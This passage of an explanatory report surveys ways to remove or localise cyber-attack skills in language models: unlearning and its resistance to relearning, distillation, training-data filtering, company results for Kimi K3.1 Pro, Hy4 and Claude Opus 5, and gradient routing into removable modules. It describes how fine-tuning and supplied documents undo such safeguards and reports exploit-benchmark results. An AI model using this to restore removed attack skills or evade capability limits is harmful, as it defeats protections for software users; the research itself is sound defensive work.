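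The multiples are less impressive than they sound. An untreated model scores about 58% on such cyber questions, so its score can fall only about 33 points before it reaches chance. If CIR lowered the score 30 times as much as the alternative did, the alternative must have lowered it by about one point at most.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from a different research group, gives more useful figures. The group tested CIR as a component of its own approach, minor component unlearning (MCU). MCU removes the strongest shared directions from the activations when calculating the loss, whereas CIR removes them when calculating the update.

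Their reason is that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the model along those strong directions, which are also the easiest for an attacker to restore. In a simplified model, the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses is about

1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T),

where σ_k² is how much activations vary along k, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. An attack long enough to reverse 95% of the change along a strong direction would reverse only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

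By the same formula, an attack 100 times as long would reverse 95% there too. Xiao and colleagues answer that the signals along weak directions are specific to individual examples and mostly cancel out when the attacker trains on many of them at once.

Their cyber results on Llama-3.1-8B are below. "MLP breaking", the loss that Sondej and Yang used with CIR, disrupts the outputs of the layers thought to store most facts. The untreated model scored 57.6% on the cyber questions and 65.1% on MMLU. The recovered share is calculated from the published scores.

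| Method | Cyber score after unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% | 64.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% | 64.7% |

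This is the best evidence so far that unlearning on cyber material can resist relearning. CIR made a large difference in a test run by another group, and it nearly eliminated the loss of general ability. MCU did little without CIR, lowering the score after relearning by less than one point when added to plain RMU. The gap between 37.2% and 31.6% could partly be due to chance, because the cyber set is small and the test uses only a fifth of it. Some of the recovery is also probably guesswork. Sondej and Yang noticed that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cyber questions where relearning raised scores, compared with 14% of the others.

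The selectivity that makes CIR robust may also limit its use against attack skills. Sondej and Yang built the forget set from the quiz, with three sentences for each question, so the method had to remove a list of known facts. Finding flaws in unfamiliar programs depends largely on general knowledge about memory, input and control flow, which CIR is designed to preserve. Unlearning 203 facts about hacking would probably leave the model about as good at hacking as before.

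### Training new weights on the old model's outputs

Deeb and Roger's tests show that knowledge can remain hidden in a model's weights after unlearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this can happen even when the model's outputs closely match those of a model that never had the knowledge. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs closely matched the English-only model's on both English and Korean text. Even so, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

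They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the same outputs, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two imitators behaved alike before relearning, but they relearned at different speeds because they had started from different weights. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

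Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. Developers already use it to make cheaper models. In practice nobody has a never-taught model to copy, so Lee and colleagues use an unlearned one:

1. They apply ordinary unlearning. The version they mostly use, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget text.
2. They make a damaged copy of the result, with each set of weights changed to (1 − α)θ + αβN. Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage.
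3. They train the damaged copy (the student) to match the probabilities that the undamaged model (the teacher) gives to each next token, using unlabelled text from the original training data.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. At this setting, the damage mostly shrinks the weights. When α and β are both 1, the student starts from purely random weights.

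The training text may still contain hazardous material, such as the sentence "the attacker then overwrites the return address". Ordinary training would teach a model to predict "address" after "return". The student instead learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word, so if the teacher assigns every word the same probability, the student doesn't learn which word comes next. The teacher's weights may still encode the skill, but the student never copies those weights intact, and the outputs it learns from don't reveal the skill.

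This depends on the teacher's probabilities being uninformative. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt left the teacher with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 6.8% and did more damage to addition and subtraction, and the student taught by the RMU model was less resistant to relearning. Shone and Dunlap found that many models put through unlearning on cyber material still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, even when they failed the quiz. A student that copies all the probabilities could learn that ranking. A developer would therefore have to check the teacher's probabilities, not just its quiz score, before distilling it.

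More damage made the student more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more compute. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, in tests of up to 500 relearning steps. Lee and colleagues report that the method uses 60 to 80% of the compute needed for that retraining. It also needs labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

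The real saving in computation may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues compare the number of training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. A training step normally takes about three times as much computation as running a model of the same size, so distillation could need closer to 80 to 107% of the computation used for retraining. The saving in labels would remain, and a developer that already planned to distil its model would need little extra computation.

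These figures come from the toy tasks. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with much milder damage (α = 0.25 and no noise). Distillation slowed relearning of both cyber and biology knowledge across seven kinds of attack, but MMLU scores fell by 4.9 points on average. Other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well, so distillation lost the clear lead it had on the toy tasks. Lee and colleagues blame this on too little training, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the full effect on a model of useful size.

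Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned image classifiers resisted relearning better the further their weights had moved from the original, which gives some support to the reasoning behind damaging the model. Adding random noise to all the weights and then retraining on the retain set was among the most resistant methods, though it reduced accuracy somewhat. Sondej and Yang, however, found that the most lasting unlearning hardly disturbs the model. The two findings may be compatible, because a model's weights can move a long way without much effect on its outputs, and removing individual pictures from a small classifier is a very different task from removing facts from a language model.

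### Which results concern attacks

The methods are hard to rank because hardly any two studies used the same test.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Material unlearned | Relearning test and result | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, as retested | 8 billion | Biology | 1,000 steps; best runs returned close to the original score | Notable on a wider range of tasks |
| MUDMAN | 14 million to 1 billion | Python code; biology | One fixed bout; 40% better than an adapted TAR | Capped at 1 MMLU point in the biology test |
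| Update-matched unlearning | 3 and 4 billion | Facts about invented and real people | Retraining on a tenth of the forget set; 28.8 points less recovery on average | At most 1.3 points with three of the base methods |
| CIR with MLP breaking | 8 billion | Cyber; biology | Retraining on related facts; 37.2% on cyber afterwards | 0.1 MMLU points |
| CIR with MLP breaking and MCU | 8 billion | Cyber; biology; dates | Same test; 31.6% on cyber afterwards | 0.4 MMLU points |
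| Distillation, toy tasks | 100 million | Korean; multiplication and division | 500 steps; about as slow as a model trained on filtered data | Aimed to keep 95% of the teacher's performance |
| Distillation, WMDP | 2 billion | Cyber; biology | Seven kinds of attack; slower relearning than without distillation | 4.9 MMLU points |

Of the methods discussed here, only CIR, MCU and distillation have published cyber results, all of them scores on multiple-choice questions. The Python and arithmetic tests do measure skills, but a developer can separate multiplication from addition, or Korean from English, far more cleanly than attack skills from programming skills.

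That overlap is a particular problem for distillation, because the student learns whatever the teacher still does well. If the teacher is good at debugging, the student starts with much of what it needs in order to learn to attack.

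## Does a model stay weak at attacks if attack material is left out of its training?

Unlearning and distillation both start from a model that already has the skill. A developer that hasn't trained its model yet can instead leave hazardous material out of the training data, which is called data filtering. Filtering has an advantage over unlearning because the model never learns what only the omitted documents could have taught it.

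A model trained on filtered data can still learn about attacks from documents the filter missed or from later fine-tuning. It may also infer the missing material from related subjects, which is much easier for attacks on software than for facts about a particular biological virus.

### Filtering out biology and weapons material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with the same design and the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

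Their filter first checks each document for keywords, which the researchers drew from the 24,453 scientific documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checks whether documents with at least two of these keywords are hazardous. Advice on avoiding infection might contain several keywords and still be kept. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

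In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training. A weaker version filtered the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed only 4.96%. In both versions, the researchers removed a good deal of harmless biology to be safe.

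The filtered models scored no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to complete an answer without being given options. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the documents the filter was designed to exclude. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Both results would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge and the filtered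 models have little to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the models' training data, and anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run a few thousand more. They think good material would be harder to get than computing power, since even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to put together. They tested only one size of model, didn't fine-tune it into an assistant, and measured only its knowledge of biology, using quiz questions.

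Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. At the chosen setting, accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed

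(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the unfiltered model had gained over guessing. In points this is very little, because the unfiltered model knew so little to begin with. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge didn't fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back, and they recommend that as a next step.

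Chen and colleagues' attempts to build a filter show how hard it is to predict whether one will work. They tested six kinds of classifier on synthetic documents, and the most accurate was a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful. Running it on all the training data was too expensive, so they used it only to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer may have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works, and training is by far the most expensive step.

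O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

An attack skill is partly precise knowledge, such as how to get around a particular memory protection, and a filter could plausibly keep that out of the training data. But much of it is ordinary coding skill, and a model that programs well may be able to work out what was left out, as Marosi and Antal's chess models did with checks.

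### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

AI companies have begun to limit cyber skills in their largest models, whose practical ability they can test. Anthropic tried to selectively reduce cyber ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Comparing it with the earlier Opus 4.6 can't show how well this worked, because a new model normally differs from its predecessor in many other ways. If cyber scores stayed level, the intervention might have cancelled out a large gain or had no effect. To isolate its effect, Opus 4.7 would have to be compared with a version of the same model trained without the intervention.

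Moonshot AI made such a comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot scaled up its later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the general coding tasks.

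It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code that the model chose, with the usual protections switched on. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. The released version still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the company announced the model, The Indian Express reported that nobody had independently verified the results.

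Allowing three attempts makes the difference look smaller than it is. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, success rates of 90.5% and 81.0% within three attempts would mean about 54% and 43% per attempt.

But the test may be too small to establish any difference. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights in November, has a table of the company's results that also includes two rival models, with 57.1% and 85.7%. All four percentages match 12, 17, 18 and 19 successes on a test with 21 tasks. If the test does have 21 tasks, the model succeeded on two fewer without the security data, which could easily be luck. The number of tasks could also be a multiple of 21, but that would make the result only somewhat firmer.

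The filtering also began late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. At best, the comparison shows what happens when a developer leaves attack material out of later training. A model that had never read any attack material might have done worse. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but the security tasks in the reinforcement learning must have given the unfiltered version some practice.

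The improvement over K3 is the more important result for anyone worried about open-weight models. Moonshot removed the security material and trained the model on a great deal else, and the model was still better at attacks than K3. Moonshot doesn't claim to have made the model weak at them. It says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Successive open-weight models can meet that standard while becoming more dangerous every year, as long as some closed model is more capable.

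Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November 2026. According to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company said it limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software.

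That finding doesn't show how much the filtering achieved, since Tencent has announced no result for an unfiltered Hy4. Comparing Hy4 with the previous model, Hy3, wouldn't settle it either. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters and Hy3 had 295 billion, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*, so the increase in size could have masked the filtering's effect. Tencent also kept practice at identifying flaws in Hy4's training, and identifying flaws is the first step in many attacks.

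Chinese companies had a commercial reason to announce such measures. Ding and Anderson report that the Ministry of Commerce had proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. This motive makes outside tests more valuable, though it is no reason to think the companies' figures are false. Alibaba took a more reliable precaution with its latest flagship Qwen model by not releasing the weights.

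### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, provides the clearest evidence of what happens without deliberate attack training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its cyber skills to general improvement. Omitting this training is a weaker measure than filtering, because Anthropic doesn't claim to have removed writing about security from the data.

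Anthropic compared Opus 5 with the earlier Opus 4.8 and with Claude Mythos 5, which is stronger at cyberattacks. It switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattack work.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
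| Firefox: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the first test, the models searched about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects for memory errors, with no clues about where to look. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding the errors but produced far fewer complete exploits.

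This difference plausibly comes from what programmers practise. A model finds a flaw by noticing a mistake such as a missing check, which every competent programmer looks for. To exploit the flaw, it has to arrange the program's memory so that the mistake overwrites exactly the right value, and then get around protections such as randomised addresses. Programmers hardly ever do this in ordinary work, so a model has less chance to learn it from general coding data. If this explanation is right, leaving attack practice out of training should reduce exploitation much more than the ability to find flaws.

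The counts of 4 and 13 are weak evidence on their own. If each of the 17 exploits had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 5% of the time. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence: Opus 5 produced 131 working exploits in 250 attempts, and Mythos 5 produced 221. However, the models started from a set of known crashes, so the test doesn't measure how well they find flaws. Partial progress in this test means gaining some control over the processor's registers, which is already an early part of exploitation. Opus 5 turned about 60% of its partly successful attempts into working exploits, and Mythos 5 about 98%.

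Opus 4.8 managed this in only about 13% of cases. Opus 5 was far better at exploitation, even though Anthropic didn't deliberately train it for that. On Chrome's JavaScript engine, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. General improvement seems to help with exploitation too, so special practice can't be the whole explanation.

The pattern could even arise without any difference in practice, because an exploit requires many things to go right in succession. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a flaw takes one difficult step and exploiting it takes twelve. One model gets each step right 95% of the time, and another 90%. They find flaws at similar rates, but complete exploits at very different ones:

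0.95¹² ≈ 54%, 0.90¹² ≈ 28%.

A larger model might easily have a small advantage of this kind at each step. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 can't separate the effects of size and practice.

The two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro should avoid this problem, since the company built both from the same base. If the 9.5-point gap is real, security data helps a model of a given size exploit flaws. But the test started from known flaws, so it doesn't address the other half of the explanation, that the filtered version remained equally good at finding them.

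Comparing models from different companies can show whether those that are similarly good at coding are also similarly good at exploitation. Moonshot's table, as ITHome reproduces it, includes Terminal-Bench, which tests general command-line work, and two exploitation tests. One of these, ExploitBench, uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
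|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-6 Astra at general command-line work but scores only half as high on ExploitGym, so exploitation ability doesn't simply follow this measure of coding ability. But the ranking on ProgramBench, another coding test in the same table, is closer to the ranking on the exploitation tests, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 31.5 and Astra at 50.0.

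The filter also doesn't fully explain Kimi's lower exploitation scores, because Kimi K3 was already behind before Moonshot removed anything. UK AISI and CAISI had found that K3 was well below the leading models at developing exploits. The Decoder connects that result with an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If this is true, those outputs may have unintentionally left out most attack material, because Anthropic's safeguards are meant to block requests for exploits. K3 would then have learned a good deal about programming from Fable and little about attacks. But the allegation is unproven, and K3 may have lagged for other reasons.

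Attacks depend partly on reliability over long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes runs in which K3 did relevant research on possible flaws but didn't carry it through to a confirmed security impact. K3 was still much more reliable at attacks than GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model. It kept better track of what it had done, understood the feedback from its tools and recovered from failed approaches. A model needs these abilities for any long programming job, so a developer can't filter them out without making a worse product.

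Such abilities can raise attack scores quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own test of multi-stage attacks. The following July, Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, completed 33.7% of a nine-challenge subset.

A model can also be dangerous without being especially good at writing exploits. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model on simulated company networks. In one simulation, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a result similar to Mythos 5's. In a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks that they had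 already entered.

These networks had common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker could make considerable progress by exploring patiently and combining known techniques. The simulations were easier than a real attack because no human defenders responded. Even so, Opus 5 produced fewer memory exploits than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, and that difference hardly mattered in these simulations.

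Leaving attack practice out of training probably slows a model's progress in exploitation, but nobody has measured by how much in a large model trained from scratch on filtered data. Finding flaws doesn't seem to require such practice. Anthropic and Tencent both treat finding flaws as mainly defensive. Anthropic lets ordinary users ask Opus 5 to find flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine. However, an attacker who learns where a flaw is can have a person or a different model write the exploit.

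### Reading the missing material

The main objection to filtering is that a model can still get the missing material while it is being used. An agent with a web browser can look up an attack technique, and anyone can paste a description of one into the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered and unfiltered models all did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models' memory without affecting their ability to understand text in the prompt.

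Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped in part. The models then resisted answering even when the prompt included a passage on the hazardous subject. Filtering leaves little hazardous knowledge for fine-tuning to recover, and circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of what it reads. But none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Circuit breaking is a form of suppression, and once fine-tuning has weakened it, the model can use the passage as well as it could use one on any other subject.

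Supporters of filtering could reply that reading helps a model less with skills than with facts. In the biology test, the passage contained the answer. An exploitation manual doesn't contain the exploit for a newly found flaw, so the model has to adapt the general method to an unfamiliar program. Moonshot's test supports this reply a little. Its model had the source code and a hint for every task, but the version trained without security data still solved fewer of them. That difference may have been luck.

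This reply probably holds better for today's weaker models than for the strongest ones. A model that programs well can learn a method from its description, try it, read the error message and correct its mistake. The more capable a model is in general, the less it needs to have seen in training, so filtering is likely to protect less as models improve.

Whether the model stays weak at attacks also depends heavily on who controls its tools and inputs. A company that runs the model itself can restrict what the model looks up and watch for attack material in prompts. With an open-weight model, the attacker chooses the tools and documents and can fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good training material would hold such attackers back. That is less likely for attacks on software than for biology, because public records of old software flaws are plentiful and a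 computer can check whether an exploit works.

For the largest models, cost may be a greater obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. ITHome puts its weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is still far too big for an ordinary computer. Most individuals couldn't afford to fine-tune it, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could.

Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material is a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. That seems fair for a developer about to release open weights, since the alternatives are mostly suppression that fine-tuning can undo. But the developer has to decide before training, and can't correct a filter that is too weak or too strict without training again. Removing the material also leaves the developer without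 a model skilled at attacks for testing its own defences, unless it trains a separate copy for that purpose or confines the skill to a removable part of the model.

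## Can an attack skill be kept in a part of the model that can be removed?

A developer that wants both a model trained to attack and one without that training could train a single model and choose in advance which weights will hold the attack skill. If everything the attack training teaches ends up in those weights, the developer can delete them without first finding the skill.

### Adapters

The simplest way to do this is with an adapter, a small set of new weights that the developer adds to a finished model. Training changes only the adapter, and the main model's weights stay fixed. In the most common kind, known as LoRA, a layer that used to compute Wx now computes

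h = Wx + BAx.

Here x is the layer's input, W is its original grid of weights, and A and B are two thin grids that hold the weights learned in the new training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter whose grids are 8 numbers wide adds only 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of that number.

Detaching the adapter drops the term BAx, so the layer computes Wx with the same W as before. If the main weights stayed fixed throughout, this meets the strict definition of removal for whatever the attack training added, and the developer doesn't need a relearning test to confirm it. Developers sometimes merge an adapter into W to make the model run faster, and they then need a stored copy of W to restore the original weights.

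The main model also keeps whatever it learned about hacking in pretraining. The detached adapter is still dangerous, because anyone who has it and the main model can rebuild the attack-trained model.

### Subtracting the weight change

If attack training has changed all of a model's weights, the developer might try to undo it by subtracting the change. Suppose a master copy has just two weights, (0.50, −0.20), and attack training moves them to (0.62, −0.35). The change is (0.12, −0.15), and subtracting it gives (0.50, −0.20) again. This removes the skill, but only by recreating the master copy, which the developer already needed to calculate the change.

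Subtraction would be more useful if it could remove only part of what a copy had learned. Suppose the same training also taught the copy a new programming language, which the developer wants to keep. Of the total change, (0.09, −0.05) came from the attack tasks and (0.03, −0.10) from the language. Ideally, the developer would subtract only the change from the attack tasks, leaving (0.53, −0.30).

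The developer can't see this split, so it estimates the attack part by training a second copy on attack tasks alone, which changes the weights by (0.07, −0.09). Subtracting the estimate gives (0.55, −0.26). The first weight still includes 0.02 from the attack training, and the second has lost 0.04 of what the first copy learned about the language. In real training, the changes don't divide this neatly, because what a model learns from one task depends on how the others have already changed its weights.

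The idea comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which reports that subtracting the weight changes from fine-tuning on one image-recognition task greatly lowered accuracy on that task, with little loss on ImageNet, a general image test. *Beyond Task Vectors* (2024) argues that plain subtraction does not account for the errors it introduces.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) shows how the trade-off changes with the strength of the subtraction when the estimate comes from a different model. Subtracting the estimate at half strength lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two general image tests. At full strength, accuracy fell by 35.2 points on the unwanted task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on the general tests. Above full strength, accuracy on the general tests fell as fast as accuracy on the unwanted task. These figures don't show whether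 the weights still held the ability to do the task.

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, subtracting a task vector can unlearn one task while preserving others that are unrelated to it or contradict it. Finding exploitable flaws and debugging are related and don't contradict each other, so this proof doesn't cover removing one while keeping the other.

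### Gradient routing

An adapter is enough if the attack training comes in a separate stage. Pretraining mixes attack write-ups with everything else. Gradient routing deals with this by choosing, for each piece of text, which weights may learn from it. If g is a group of weights and i a piece of text, the update is roughly

change in θ_g = −η · m(g, i) · ∂L_i/∂θ_g,

where L_i is the model's prediction error on the text and η sets the size of the step. The developer supplies m, which is 1 if the text may teach that group and 0 if it may not. Ordinary training is the case where m is always 1.

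Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. For language models, they add neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while steering what it learns from hazardous text into those neurons, and then delete them. A very short round of training on ordinary text repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

A later version, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, sorts the training text into three groups.

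| Text | Weights the model uses to read it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Removable part only |
| Labelled ordinary | Main part only | Main part only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The model processes hazardous text with all its weights, so the removable part can build on the main part's general knowledge without relearning English or programming. Switching off the removable part for some of the ordinary text trains the main part to work alone, as it must after the deletion.

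The unlabelled group contains most of the ordinary text and any hazardous text that the labelling missed. Cloud and colleagues propose that much of the attack knowledge in the missed text still goes to the removable part rather than the main part, an effect they call absorption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model needs a score of 10 to predict the next word of an attack write-up, and that this score is the sum of contributions from the main and removable parts. After some training on labelled write-ups, the removable part contributes 8 and the main part contributes 1 from general knowledge. On an unlabelled write-up, the total is then only 1 short. If the two parts learn equally fast, each adds 0.5, and the main part ends at 1.5. Without the removable part, training on the same text could have raised the main part's contribution from 1 to 10.

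Cloud and colleagues saw signs of absorption when they routed a single word, "California", to one number in a model's internal representation. Words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that number.

Their tests of removal gave less clear results. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, routing removed knowledge of forest stories better than data filtering did when some of those stories were unlabelled. But when every story was labelled, and after correcting for general damage to the model, routing was no more resistant to retraining than RMU.

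They also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters. At first, deleting the neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of hazardous text. The lasting damage was mostly confined to virology only after they briefly repaired the model and then retrained it on two hazardous documents.

### Localising a language and a science

Shilov and colleagues published their version, selective gradient masking, in December 2025 through the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic describes the general aim as localising knowledge in a removable part of the weights. Selective gradient masking blocks updates to the main weights directly. The original method blocked signals at certain points inside the network, which disrupted learning elsewhere and still let some hazardous text change the main weights.

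The researchers first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They measured how much leaked into the main part of the model by estimating how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to predict it equally well. In one run, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the removable part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of 0.7%. If they had used data filtering instead, the whole model would have learned from every Spanish story the filter missed.

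Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are all tiny, so it is hard to know whether the trend would continue in larger ones.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabelled text changed the removable and main weights. Spanish text changed the removable weights much more than English text did, as absorption predicts, but it changed the main weights almost as much as English text did. They suspect that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size, so absorption is an incomplete explanation.

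Their more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model. They tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. After the deletion, they fine-tuned the model on biology to see how long it would take to match an ordinary model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
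| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

If the most strictly filtered model is used as the never-taught model, the relearning ratio is 1 for selective gradient masking and 0.14 for RMU. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its being slightly weaker in general. It needed about 5 to 6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same level on general topics. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally weak in general, its later relearning matched that of the model with only biology filtered out. That is still much more resistance than RMU showed.

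### GRAM

AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended routing to several subjects at once in July 2026. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large main part and several small modules, one for each subject:

h_out = E_main(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …

Each E is one part's contribution, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training on cybersecurity text, the main part and the cybersecurity module are on. Training always updates the module, and it updates the main part with a probability that the developer chooses. On general text, training always updates the main part, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the main part works with or without it.

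In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights were frozen only about half the time while the model learned from hazardous text, although the paper describes them as frozen. Freezing them more often would isolate the hazardous subject better but make the model worse at that subject when the removable module is on.

That experiment used 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. The training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 configurations. Data filtering would need a separate run for each. Roland and colleagues mainly compared the five configurations with at most one module on,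 and also tested all four modules together.

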